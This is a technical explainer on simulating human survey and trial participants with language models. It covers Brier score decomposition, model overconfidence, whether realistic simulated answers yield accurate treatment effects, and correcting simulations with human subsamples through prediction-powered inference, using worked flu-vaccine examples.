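| The model writes text, then a second copy turns it into a number | 85% | 0.72 |
| Semantic-similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 |

The 90% measures how well the simulation ranks products relative to how well one group of people predicts another, not the share of simulated consumers who answered correctly. Maier and colleagues randomly split the participants in each survey into two halves 2,000 times, each time calculating the correlation between the halves' average ratings across the 57 products. Because the products were almost equally popular, with averages around 4.0 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, chance differences between the halves kept this correlation well below 1. They also calculated the correlation between the simulated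 averages and one human half, and divided it by the correlation between the two halves. If the halves correlated at 0.60, for example, a simulation that correlated at 0.54 with one half would score 90%.

Correlation ignores scale, so it can be high even when the simulated differences are exaggerated. The simulated averages were far more spread out than the human ones because the models rated unattractive products lower than people did. A company would still need the slope correction to estimate how much more popular one product would be than another.

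Simulated ratings can also have a realistic distribution while barely depending on the product being rated. When the researchers removed all demographic facts from Gemini's prompt, its distributions became even more realistic, with a similarity of 0.91 and an average that exactly matched the human one. But the correlation fell from 92% to 50% of the human maximum. Without a persona, the model gave nearly every product a high rating, much as the real participants did.

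Semantic-similarity rating reached 88% of the maximum, compared with 65% for LightGBM, a conventional prediction program based on decision trees. LightGBM learned from half of the surveys, using only demographic facts and broad product features, and was tested on the other half. The reference statements also affect the results. On a different question, about how relevant the product idea was, semantic-similarity rating with Gemini scored 82%, below the 91% for the method in which a second copy of the model assigns the number. All of this evidence covers one type of product in one country, and two models that are now well behind the best.

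### Individual probabilities and the Brier score

Overconfidence about a single person is harder to see, because a probability can't be checked against one yes-or-no outcome. Someone with a 95% chance of getting vaccinated may still not do it. Checking the probability requires outcomes for many people who were assigned the same one.

Simulated participants tend to produce extreme probabilities because their answers bunch together. If a model gives the same answer in every run of a persona, the share of "yes" answers is 0% or 100%. Researchers can often get a less extreme figure by asking the model once for the probability.

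The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each predicted probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = [(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + … + (p_N − y_N)²] / N

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and giving everyone 50% scores 0.25.

In an invented example, 30 of 100 people get a flu vaccine. A model gives 40 of the 100 a 0.95 probability of getting it, but only 20 of them do. It gives the other 60 a probability of 0.05, and 10 of them get it. The squared error is 0.05² = 0.0025 for each person the model gets right and 0.95² = 0.9025 for each person it gets wrong. The model is right about 70 people and wrong about 30, so its Brier score, the mean squared error, is (70 × 0.0025 + 30 × 0.9025) / 100 = 0.2725.

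A forecaster who knew only the overall rate and gave everyone 30% would score 0.21. The model seems to have done worse than a guess that doesn't distinguish between people at all, yet the people to whom it gave a high probability were three times as likely to get the vaccine as the others. To see both facts at once, the researcher splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

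- Uncertainty depends only on how common the outcome is. With a rate of 30%, it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, whatever the model predicts.
- Miscalibration is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual rate in each group, weighted by the group's size. Here it is 0.4 × (0.95 − 0.5)² + 0.6 × (0.05 − 0.167)² = 0.089.
- Discrimination is the squared gap between each group's actual rate and the overall rate, weighted in the same way. It is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.167 − 0.3)² = 0.027.

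| Forecast | Uncertainty | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities | 0.210 | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.2725 |
| 30% for everyone | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| The model, recalibrated | 0.210 | 0 | 0.027 | 0.183 |

Recalibration replaces the model's forecasts of 0.95 and 0.05 with 0.5 and 0.167, the rates at which the two groups actually got the vaccine. The model was overconfident but still informative, since the recalibrated forecast scores better than giving everyone 30%. Accuracy would not have shown this, because the model is right about 70% of people, the same share as a rule that predicts nobody gets the vaccine.

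Most models give many different probabilities, with few people at each. The researcher can then sort people into bands, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and compare the average prediction in each band with the actual rate. A smoother correction works on the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*):

log-odds of corrected probability = a + b × log-odds of model's probability

In the example, *a* is −0.80 and *b* is 0.27. A probability of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39, so the corrected log-odds are −0.80 + 0.27 × 1.39 = −0.43, a probability of about 0.40. As with the slope for treatment effects, a value of *b* below 1 is a sign of overconfidence. The negative *a* corrects a separate error: the model's probabilities implied 41 vaccinations on average, but only 30 took place.

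As with effects, the researcher should fit the correction on one set of people and score it on another, since the score of 0.183 comes from the same 100 people who supplied the corrected rates. The researcher then draws each simulated participant's answer at random using the corrected probabilities. On average, half of the first group and a sixth of the second get the vaccine, which restores the overall rate of 30%. If each participant instead took their more likely action, nobody in the second group would get it.

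### A model's confidence in its own answers

A model may predict a 0.95 probability that a woman will get a vaccine and also report 95% confidence in that forecast. The confidence figure is a claim about the model itself, and it can be wrong even if the model's predictions about people are well calibrated.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, studied this second kind of confidence. They generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, then asked five models from 2022 to 2024 for an answer and the probability that it was correct. All five overestimated how often they were right, by 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 and up to 60 for GPT-3.5. People who answered a sample of the same questions expected to be right 70% of the time and were right 66% of the time.

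People and models differed most when they were unsure. People who reported a 50% chance of being right were right 54% of the time. For GPT-4o and o1, each 10-point drop in stated confidence went with a drop of about 25 points in accuracy. At that rate, a model that is right 85% of the time when it reports complete certainty would be right only about 60% of the time when it reports 90%. A researcher might therefore put too much trust in a forecast that a model reports with 90% confidence.

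Researchers who use a model can become overconfident too. In a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, people could revise their answers after seeing a model's. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points. When they also saw how confident the model was, their overconfidence grew by 7.6 points, with no significant further gain in accuracy.

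Newer models exaggerate treatment effects less when they forecast them directly, but simulated survey answers have improved less. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* found that neither switching to GPT-5 with step-by-step reasoning nor adding extra data reliably improved the answers, and newer models did not help in the company's 2026 tests either. Of the five models that Sun and colleagues tested, o1 had the smallest gap between stated confidence and accuracy, mainly because it got more answers right; stated confidence was similar across all five. They doubt that more training data or larger models will eliminate the gap.

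A research team can check its own model's calibration by having it state a probability with every forecast, such as the probability that a reminder will raise vaccination by at least 2 percentage points. Once the trials are over, the team can use the Brier score and its three components (reliability, resolution and uncertainty) to judge whether to give those probabilities any weight.

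## Whether realistic answers mean accurate effects

Correcting a simulation requires human data, but a health authority that has not yet run its trial has no data on people who received the reminder. It can only compare simulated answers with what it already knows, such as last winter's vaccination rate. Researchers call the resemblance between simulated and human answers statistical realism. Hullman and colleagues describe the usual practice as "validate-then-simulate", in which a team shows that a model matches people on existing data, then relies on the model where no human data exist.

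A simulation of the flu reminder trial can come close to the real vaccination rate in both arms and still get the reminder's effect wrong. It can even reverse the effect's direction, as in this invented example.

| | Vaccinated, control arm | Vaccinated, message arm | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| The simulation | 33% | 32% | −1 point |

The simulation is within 3 points of the truth in both arms, yet it predicts that the reminder discourages people. The error in the effect is the message arm's error minus the control arm's, or −2 − 3 = −5, so errors in opposite directions add up. An authority that accepted any simulation within 3 points of the truth in each arm could accept a predicted effect anywhere from −2 to 10 points.

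### A test with 59,508 participants

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether more realistic simulations also give more accurate effects. They used a climate change experiment with known results, reported in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. In that experiment, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control arm that read a literary passage. One intervention told participants how many climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, and another asked them to write a letter to a child who would read it 25 years later. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, reports 59,508 eligible participants. Li and Ji report 62 countries because they combine Taiwan with China.

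Li and Ji used three outcomes, all converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Two were attitudes, belief in climate change and support for climate policies. The third was an action. Participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-searching task, and each page paid for planting one real tree. The effects on human participants were small. Interventions raised belief by at most 2.3 points and policy support by at most 2.6. No intervention increased tree planting, and several reduced it.

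Li and Ji simulated every participant with three small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The prompt described the person's age, gender, country, education, household appliances, political views and estimate of how many climate scientists agree. For people in a treated arm, it also included the intervention text. The answer error is the average distance between a simulated answer and the real person's answer. The effect error is the distance between the simulated and real treatment effects in each country. For comparison, Li and Ji fitted two ordinary regressions to the human data.

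| | Answer error, regressions | Answer error, language models | Effect error, regressions | Effect error, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 15.3–15.4 | 16.0–18.0 | 3.0 | 6.5–12.5 |
| Policy support | 13.9–14.1 | 15.2–17.2 | 2.9 | 3.3–6.5 |
| Tree planting | 39.7–41.5 | 40.7–43.2 | 7.0–7.2 | 8.4–16.4 |
| All three | 23.0–23.7 | 24.3–26.1 | 4.3–4.4 | 8.7–9.4 |

The language models' answer error was only 1.07 times that of the regressions, but their effect error was 2.1 times as large. The regressions had the advantage of learning from other participants in the same experiment, and their effect error may have been close to the lowest possible. Each country had about 80 people per arm on average, so if belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance alone would move a measured effect about 3 points from its true value, which is about the size of the regressions'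 effect error. Most of the language models' effect errors were well above that, although Gemini's came close on policy support.

Realistic answers were also a poor guide to where the effects were accurate. Across countries, models and prompts, the rank correlation between answer error and effect error was 0.10, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. For GPT-4o-mini, three countries (Chile, China and Portugal) were among both the ten with the most realistic answers and the ten with the most accurate effects. Two random lists of ten would typically share one or two. Chance variation in the human results weakens the measured correlation, so the true one may be somewhat higher.

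### Choosing a prompt for its realism

A team that cannot see treatment effects will naturally pick the prompt that produces the most realistic answers. Li and Ji imitated this by trying five additions to the basic prompt on 5,093 people from the control arm. They then used two of the additions in the full test.

The first addition showed the model the answers of six similar people from the same country and arm. It gave the lowest answer error with all three models, so a team selecting for realism would have chosen it. But it increased the effect error in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, the effect error rose from 16.4 to 36.7 points with Gemini and from 8.4 to 44.2 with Claude. The reason is unclear, since the examples for treated participants came from people who had received the same treatment. A team forecasting a new trial would not have such examples.

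The other addition made the model reason through Value-Belief-Norm theory, a psychological account of why people act to protect the environment. According to the theory, values shape how aware people are of environmental harm and how responsible they hold people for it, which in turn creates a sense of personal obligation to act. The prompt had two steps:

1. The model picks two to four relevant facts from the person's profile and judges whether the person mainly values status and wealth, the welfare of others and nature, or a mixture. It then rates the person's awareness of harm, sense of human responsibility and feeling of obligation as low, medium or high.
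2. The model answers the survey as that person, using these ratings as a guide.

One profile describes a 39-year-old American man who rates himself 87 on social issues, on a scale from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative), and thinks 51% of climate scientists blame human activity. The first step might rate him low on all three, and the model would then predict weak belief and few trees.

This prompt reduced the effect error in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall, though the regressions still did better. Its answers were not consistently more realistic than those from the basic prompt. The lower error does not show that the theory itself helped, because the real effects were close to zero and anything that makes a model react less to the message will reduce the error. Li and Ji also tried a general instruction to reason step by step, but they dropped it because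 its answers were the least realistic, so they never measured its effect error in the full test.

The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in answer error, but the prompt and its interaction with the outcome explained between 21% and 65% of the variation in effect error. Realism therefore barely differs between prompts, which makes it little help in choosing one.

Li and Ji repeated the comparison on two more climate experiments. One tested six ways of preparing people to resist climate disinformation, with 5,948 participants in 12 countries. The other tested two messages about the scientific consensus, with 14,837 participants in 27 countries.

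| Prompt | Disinformation: answer error | Disinformation: effect error | Consensus: answer error | Consensus: effect error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 28.1 | 26.5 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Answers of six similar people | 21.1 | 19.3 | 10.7 | 3.2 |
| Value-Belief-Norm reasoning | 29.7 | 4.3 | 11.5 | 2.9 |

In both experiments, the prompt with the least realistic answers gave the most accurate effects. But the evidence that realism makes effects less accurate is weaker here. In the disinformation experiment, adding similar people's answers improved both realism and accuracy, and in the consensus experiment the three prompts hardly differed.

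### Simulated people act on their beliefs too readily

The largest errors were for tree planting, the only outcome that required effort. People often fail to act on their attitudes, which psychologists call the attitude-behaviour gap. Among the human participants, the correlation between believing in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's answers it was 0.39 with the basic prompt, 0.49 with similar people's answers and 0.75 with Value-Belief-Norm reasoning, even though Li and Ji asked about belief and action in separate runs. They suspect that the models partly infer people's actions from their beliefs.

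To test whether the simulated actions depended on the message, Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions. One version changed only the wording, another removed the persuasive content and a third reversed it. The reversed consensus message, for example, blamed climate change on natural cycles. GPT-4o-mini's simulated attitudes mostly changed as expected. Reversing the consensus message cut the model's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points and on policy support by 3.7. The error for tree planting showed no such pattern. It fell by 0.4 points with the new wording, rose by 3.5 without the persuasive content and fell by 1.3 with the reversed message.

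Telling the model to distinguish attitudes from actions did not solve the problem. Instructing it to infer them separately increased the error for tree planting with all three interventions. Another instruction explained that behaviour usually changes less than attitudes because of habit and cost. It reduced the error by 2.1 points for the consensus message, made almost no difference for a message about changing social norms and increased the error by 8.1 points for an exercise in imagining one's future self. The tight link between belief and action is therefore only part of the explanation. Value-Belief-Norm reasoning made that link tighter than any other prompt did and still produced the most accurate effects.

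In the human experiment, Vlasceanu and colleagues found that the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, and they suggest that participants had limited time. When they adjusted for time spent, five interventions appeared to increase planting. Models may not reproduce this effect of time, because simulated participants do not get tired or run out of time, and the text of an intervention does not mention how long it takes.

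Other tests also find that actions are harder to simulate than opinions. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets, reports that models do best on survey questions about opinions and worse on choices, such as gambles and moral dilemmas. Simulated people can also act against their beliefs more often than real people do. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment in which 929 Americans played robbers choosing between two guarded beaches. When people thought one beach was more likely to have new security, they still attacked it 24.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 attacked the beach it thought more likely to have new security almost every time.

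Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a quarter of the human data. The rate fell to about 24%, and the spread of stated beliefs became much closer to the human one, but the relationships between the variables remained unreliable. The best fine-tuned model reproduced 10 of the 13 statistically significant regression coefficients from the original analysis with the right sign. It also produced three significant results that were not significant in the human data.

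### Intentions and vaccinations

Vaccination is also an action, and people's survey answers about it can point to the wrong intervention. Dai, Saccardo and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, ran a trial with 93,354 patients of a Californian health system. Without a text reminder, 13.9% got their first dose at the health system within four weeks, and a reminder added 3.6 percentage points. Telling patients to "claim your dose", as if it already belonged to them, added another 1.1 points. A link to a video about the vaccine made no detectable difference.

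The researchers also described these messages to people online and asked about their intentions. The results were reversed, with the video raising intentions and the ownership wording failing to do so. Someone relying on a simulation that perfectly reproduced the online survey would have chosen the video.

*Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations* reports a Swedish trial in which asking people for arguments in favour of vaccination raised intentions to get vaccinated by 2.7 percentage points. Vaccination itself rose by 1.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results are compatible with an equal rise in both, but they do not support treating a change in intentions as a change in vaccinations.

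### Right direction, wrong distribution

Models can also reproduce an experiment's effects without giving realistic answers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, on nine experiments from operations management, the study of how firms run stock, supply chains and queues. An experiment counted as reproduced if the simulated effect had the right direction and was statistically significant. The largest Qwen model, with 72 billion parameters, reproduced seven of the nine, and the smallest, with 7 billion, reproduced three. Experiments in which players had to interpret one another's behaviour were the hardest to reproduce.

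In one experiment, participants ordered stock before knowing how many customers would come. People order too little of high-profit products and too much of low-profit ones, and nearly all the models did the same. But human orders varied widely, while even the strongest models kept choosing the same few quantities. For Llama 70B, too little variation accounted for more than 70% of the distance between simulated and human distributions in four of the nine experiments.

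Attempts to make the answers more realistic had mixed results. A higher temperature usually brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one, but the best setting varied between experiments, and very high settings often produced unusable answers. In another inventory experiment, people ordered more when they paid for the stock themselves than when customers paid in advance. Llama ordered an average of 9.2 units in the first condition and 7.9 in the second. Asking it to explain its reasoning before answering raised these averages to 10.0 and 9.5, closer to the human averages, but shrank the difference between the conditions from 1.3 units to less than 0.5.

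Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* that an experiment's text states the treatment directly, whereas a short profile leaves out most of what makes people differ. This may be why the direction of an effect is easier to predict than the distribution of responses. When they simulated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o, effects on individuals matched the human findings in all three, and effects on groups had the right direction in five of six comparisons. Li and Ji's results fit this explanation, since the models did better with messages that state what other people do than with exercises that rely on imagination.

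Getting the direction right is a lower standard than Li and Ji's, which measures the size of the effect. It is also easier to meet when answers vary too little, because small differences then become significant. Newer models still have this problem. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They got 79% to 83% of effect directions right, but correctly predicted no effect in only two to five of the comparisons where people showed none. Chiron, the model introduced in the paper, did so in 14 and got 90.5% of directions right, and its distributions were also closer to the human ones. Realism and accuracy can therefore improve together, particularly when the main fault is too little variation.

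### What to validate before a trial

If many similar experiments with known results exist, a team can ignore realism and score each model and prompt by how far its estimated effects are from the known ones. It should keep some experiments back for a final test and check that the simulation beats a forecast of no effect, which is hard to beat when most effects are small. Li and Ji recommend reporting results separately for each type of outcome and intervention. An average would have hidden that Gemini's effect estimates were off by 3.3 points for policy support and 16.4 for tree planting. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) recommends checking every hypothesis and every model against human results, because models differ in how strongly they respond to the same treatment.

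When only a few benchmarks are available, Li and Ji suggest calibrating against experiments with a similar scenario or mechanism, or running a small pilot. A health authority without any trials of text reminders might have trials of reminder letters. A pilot is far too small to confirm a 4-point effect. It can show whether the simulated vaccination rates are realistic, but in the climate experiments realistic answers did not mean accurate effects. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, models trained on a pilot matched the vaccination rate in each arm without learning how the interventions changed it.

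Even without human results to compare against, the authority can edit the message and check whether the simulated effect changes sensibly. It might replace the reminder with a notice about clinic parking or a text arguing against vaccination. If simulated vaccinations rise as much as they did with the original reminder, the authority should discard the forecast. If they don't, the simulation has passed a test of coherence. GPT-4o-mini largely passed such a test for belief in climate change but still overestimated the effects. Li and Ji advise using such forecasts only to choose which designs to test on people.

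## Bias, variance and combining simulated with human participants

A health authority with a limited budget can pay for some real participants or for a very large number of simulated ones. To compare the two, statisticians use the mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the true value if someone repeated the study many times. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

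Adding simulated participants reduces the variance of an estimate but not its bias, so the mean squared error cannot fall below the squared bias. Combining the simulated answers with human ones can remove the bias, but the corrected estimate is often only slightly more precise than one from the human answers alone.

### How many people a biased simulation is worth

Suppose 30% of adults get a flu vaccine without a reminder, and a simulation's estimate of the reminder's effect is off by 4 percentage points. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is the rate times one minus the rate, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so with *n* people per arm its variance is about 2 × 0.21 / *n*. A human trial has no bias, and its variance equals the simulation's squared bias when

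2 × 0.21 / n = 0.04², so n = 0.42 / 0.0016 ≈ 262

The simulation is therefore about as accurate as a study with 262 people per arm, even if the authority runs a million simulated participants. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) and assumes that simulated answers vary as much as human ones.

| Participants per arm | Human trial, typical error (points) | Simulation, typical error (points) |
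|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| 262 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 4.0 |

With 10,000 simulated participants per arm, the simulation's 95% confidence interval would extend only 1.3 points either side of an estimate that is 4 points wrong, so it would exclude the true value.

A simulation with a bias of 2 points is worth 1,050 people per arm, but one with a bias of 4 points is worth 262, and one with 8 points only 66. A simulation can be worth 262 people per arm without providing any information about the reminder's effect. If the real effect is 4 points, a forecast of no effect is also off by 4 points, so it is worth the same 262 people.

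An error in the predicted average barely changes the accuracy score for individual predictions. If 30% of people get the vaccine, predicting a 34% probability for everyone instead of 30% raises the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.21 + 0.04², or 0.2116, an increase of less than 1%. A team that checks only individual predictions could easily miss a bias as large as the effect it wants to measure.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (Yang, 2026) uses the same decomposition to argue for replacing some human experiments. Yang proves that, with enough training data, a model's expected error approaches the unavoidable variation in human answers plus the squared bias. If the bias is negligible, the model predicts average responses about as well as any method could. But Yang's proof assumes that the training data represent the population, and Yang excludes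 safety-critical uses and kinds of experiment with no counterpart in the training data. Researchers also need human data to find out whether the bias is negligible.

### Consistent answers that miss the human ones

Getting the same result from repeated simulations shows that the variance is low, but not whether the results are biased. Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr tested variance and bias separately, according to *Consistently Wrong* on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026). They ran the same survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three weekly waves, each with a human sample recruited through Prolific, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. In total, the data had 11,648 observations and 123 survey variables.

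The team generated synthetic respondents in three ways and scored how well each kind of sample reproduced its own results from wave to wave.

| Sample | Consistency across waves (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Many respondents from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| Varied personas first, then expanded into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| Human participants | 0.87 |

The best synthetic samples were almost as consistent as the human ones, but their average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all conditions. The more elaborate methods improved consistency much more than agreement. A company that ran its synthetic survey three times and got the same answer each time could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

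Consistency also varied between questions. Demographic facts and broad preferences were fairly stable, while perceptions of products and relationships between variables were much less stable.

### Heuristic and statistically calibrated use

Hullman and colleagues class validate-then-simulate as a heuristic approach, which offers no statistical guarantee that a good match between simulated and human answers in one study will carry over to the next. Some researchers also test the match indirectly, by asking human judges to tell simulated answers from real ones, which measures how plausible the answers look. In statistical calibration, the alternative, researchers collect human answers for part of the study, measure the model's error on them and correct the final estimate for it.

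Hullman and colleagues reject heuristic use for confirming a hypothesis because small errors can differ systematically between the groups a researcher is comparing. In a hypothetical example, a model predicts whether each of 2,000 trial participants gets a flu vaccine and is right for 90% of the people in each arm.

| | Control arm | Message arm |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actually vaccinated | 300 | 340 |
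| Wrongly predicted to get the vaccine | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly predicted not to get it | 50 | 20 |
| Predicted to be vaccinated | 300 | 400 |

The errors cancel in the control arm but not in the message arm, so the predicted effect is 10 percentage points instead of 4. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment by Naoki Egami and colleagues in which 90% accurate labels produced an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

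Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, set out what a researcher must establish before relying on model output. The requirements depend on the task:

- For forecasting, the only condition is that there is no leakage.
- For estimating a quantity such as a treatment effect, the model would also have to reproduce the human measurement without error. Knowing that every error is small is not enough, because small errors can still be related to the variables in the analysis.

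Ludwig and colleagues treat simulating participants as an estimation problem. They consider the required assumption, that the model's answers contain no error, very hard to defend. They therefore recommend collecting human answers for a random part of the data, called a validation sample. They say simulated participants can "amplify" a human sample but not fully replace it.

A validation sample also limits how much a researcher's choice of prompt can affect the result. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, label financial headlines as good or bad news, using nine prompts for each model. The estimated relationship between these labels and stock returns varied in size and even in direction depending on the model and prompt. After correction with human labels, every model and prompt estimates the same quantity, although some do so more precisely than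 others.

Hullman and colleagues describe a way to measure a model's accuracy even if it might have seen some of the material in training. The researcher lists every scenario of interest and chooses at random which ones to test on people. A health authority with thirty draft reminders could test ten on people, then use five of the results to pick the best prompt and the other five to measure the model's accuracy with that prompt. Because the ten reminders were chosen at random, the accuracy on those last five is a fair estimate for the full list, though a very rough one with so few results. The estimate would not apply to a reminder written later.

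### Correcting predictions with a human subsample

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known method for removing a model's error. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains its variants. In a hypothetical example, a health authority has basic facts about 4,000 adults and wants to know how many of them got a flu vaccine, but can afford to survey only 1,000.

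1. The authority picks 1,000 of the 4,000 people at random and asks them. Of these, 30% got the vaccine.
2. A model predicts each person's probability of getting the vaccine for all 4,000, with the same prompt. The average prediction is 43% for the 1,000 people surveyed and 44% for the other 3,000.
3. The authority measures the model's error on the people it surveyed. The model predicted 43% and the real figure was 30%, so its predictions are 13 points too high.
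4. It subtracts this error from the average prediction for the other 3,000, which gives 44 − 13 = 31%.
5. It decides how much weight to give the predictions, because full weight may be too much.

The weighted estimate is

estimate = human average + λ × (average prediction for people not surveyed − average prediction for people surveyed)

With a weight λ of 1, the estimate is 30 + 1 × (44 − 43) = 31%, as in step 4. With a weight of 0, the authority ignores the model and reports 30%. The 13-point bias cancels out because it is in both average predictions. The model contributes only the 1-point difference between them, which suggests that the people surveyed happened to be slightly less likely to get vaccinated than the rest.

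Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the weight that makes the estimate most precise in *No Free Lunch*. If *Y* is the outcome, *F* the prediction, *n* the number of people surveyed and *N* the number with predictions only, the best weight is

λ = Cov(Y, F) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(F)]

Suppose the predictions have a standard deviation of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.39 with the outcomes, whose standard deviation is √0.21, or about 0.46. The covariance is then 0.39 × 0.46 × 0.25 = 0.045, and the best weight is 0.045 / (1.33 × 0.0625), or about 0.54. With this weight, the authority would report 30.5%.

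Survey statisticians have used both versions of this estimate for decades, calling the one with full weight the difference estimator and the one with a tuned weight the generalised regression estimator. According to Song and colleagues, the new developments are that the predictions can come from a model whose workings nobody understands, and that researchers have extended the method from averages to regression coefficients and other quantities.

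### How much precision the predictions add

The variance of the weighted estimate is

Var(Y)/n − 2λ × Cov(Y, F)/n + λ² × Var(F) × (1/n + 1/N)

Putting in the best weight and simplifying gives the variance of the human average, Var(Y)/n, multiplied by 1 − ρ²N/(n + N), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Precision therefore improves as if the human sample had grown by a factor of

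gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²N/(n + N))

In the example, *N* is three times *n*, so N/(n + N) is 0.75. With a correlation of 0.39, the gain is 1 / (1 − 0.152 × 0.75) = 1.13. Together, the 1,000 human answers and 3,000 predictions are about as informative as 1,130 human answers alone.

| Correlation of predictions with outcomes | Gain with three predictions per human answer | Gain with unlimited predictions |
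|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3% | 4% |
| 0.39 | 13% | 18% |
| 0.60 | 37% | 56% |
| 0.82 | 102% | 205% |

With three predictions per human answer, doubling the effective sample size requires a correlation of about 0.82 between the predictions and the human answers. More predictions help little when the correlation is low. At 0.39, even a million predictions would increase the effective sample size by no more than 18%.

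How much simulated participants can add to a human sample depends on the correlation between predicted and actual answers across individuals who face the same question in the same arm. The 0.85 that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported for GPT-4 is a different correlation, which compares average effects across experiments. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built had an individual-level correlation of only about 0.2. At that level, even an unlimited number of twins would make a human sample only 4% more informative.

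Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data gave no more precision than 11,275 human decisions would have, a gain of at most about 13%. For a simple average, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions. Another study, which used two large surveys and 100 human answers, found a gain of up to 14%.

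Hullman and colleagues expect better models and estimators to raise these figures, but the figures are also limited because people are inconsistent and their views on one issue often don't predict their views on another. Predictions are more useful for labelling text, where people mostly agree on the right answer. Ludwig and colleagues tested this on 5,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress. Models labelled the policy topic of every bill, and the researchers used human labels for only 250. Estimates that used those human labels to correct the models' labels were more accurate on average than estimates from the human labels alone, for every model, prompt and analysis they tried. This result is little evidence of how well models can predict whether a particular person will get a vaccine.

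### When predictions make the estimate worse

Giving the predictions full weight can make an estimate less precise than the human answers alone if the predictions vary a lot but correlate only weakly with the outcomes. Suppose the authority replaces the predicted probabilities with simulated yes-or-no answers, which vary as much as the human ones do. Even if the correlation stays at 0.39, the variance of the fully weighted estimate is 55% larger than that of the human average, so an estimate from 1,000 human answers and 3,000 simulated ones would be about as precise as one from 640 human answers alone.

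Stretching simulated answers so that they vary as much as human ones can have the same effect, even though the answers then look more realistic. Tuning the weight solves this, because the best weight shrinks as the predictions become more spread out.

But the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the human sample, and Mani and colleagues show that this adds variance. If the answers and predictions follow a normal distribution, the tuned estimate beats the human average only when the correlation between them exceeds 1/√(n − 2). The threshold is about 0.10 with 100 human answers and 0.24 with 20, so a pilot of 20 people would gain nothing from predictions as weak as those of the digital twins.

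Using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the estimate can also make the result look too precise. Mani and colleagues showed this with AlphaFold predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. With 20 true values, the confidence intervals were narrower than those from the true values alone but contained the right answer only 87% of the time. Researchers can address this with cross-fitting, in which they split the human sample in half, choose the weight on one half and apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. Cross-fitting raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or about 0.14 for 100 people and 0.35 for 20.

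The method does not require the model to be accurate, but Song and colleagues list three conditions that it does require:

- The people who supply human answers must be a random sample of the population the researcher wants to describe. If mostly vaccine enthusiasts reply to the survey, the error measured on them may be wrong for everyone else. An analysis of the human answers alone would be biased too, and the basic method does nothing to repair it.
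- The model must not have been trained on the human answers used for the correction. If a team fine-tunes a model on its pilot and then measures the error on the same pilot, the error will look too small. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their tests on housing prices it produced confidence intervals that were too narrow. A team with only one sample can fine-tune on part of it and predict the rest, then rotate the parts.
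- The facts that go into the prompt must be available for everyone, including the people without human answers.

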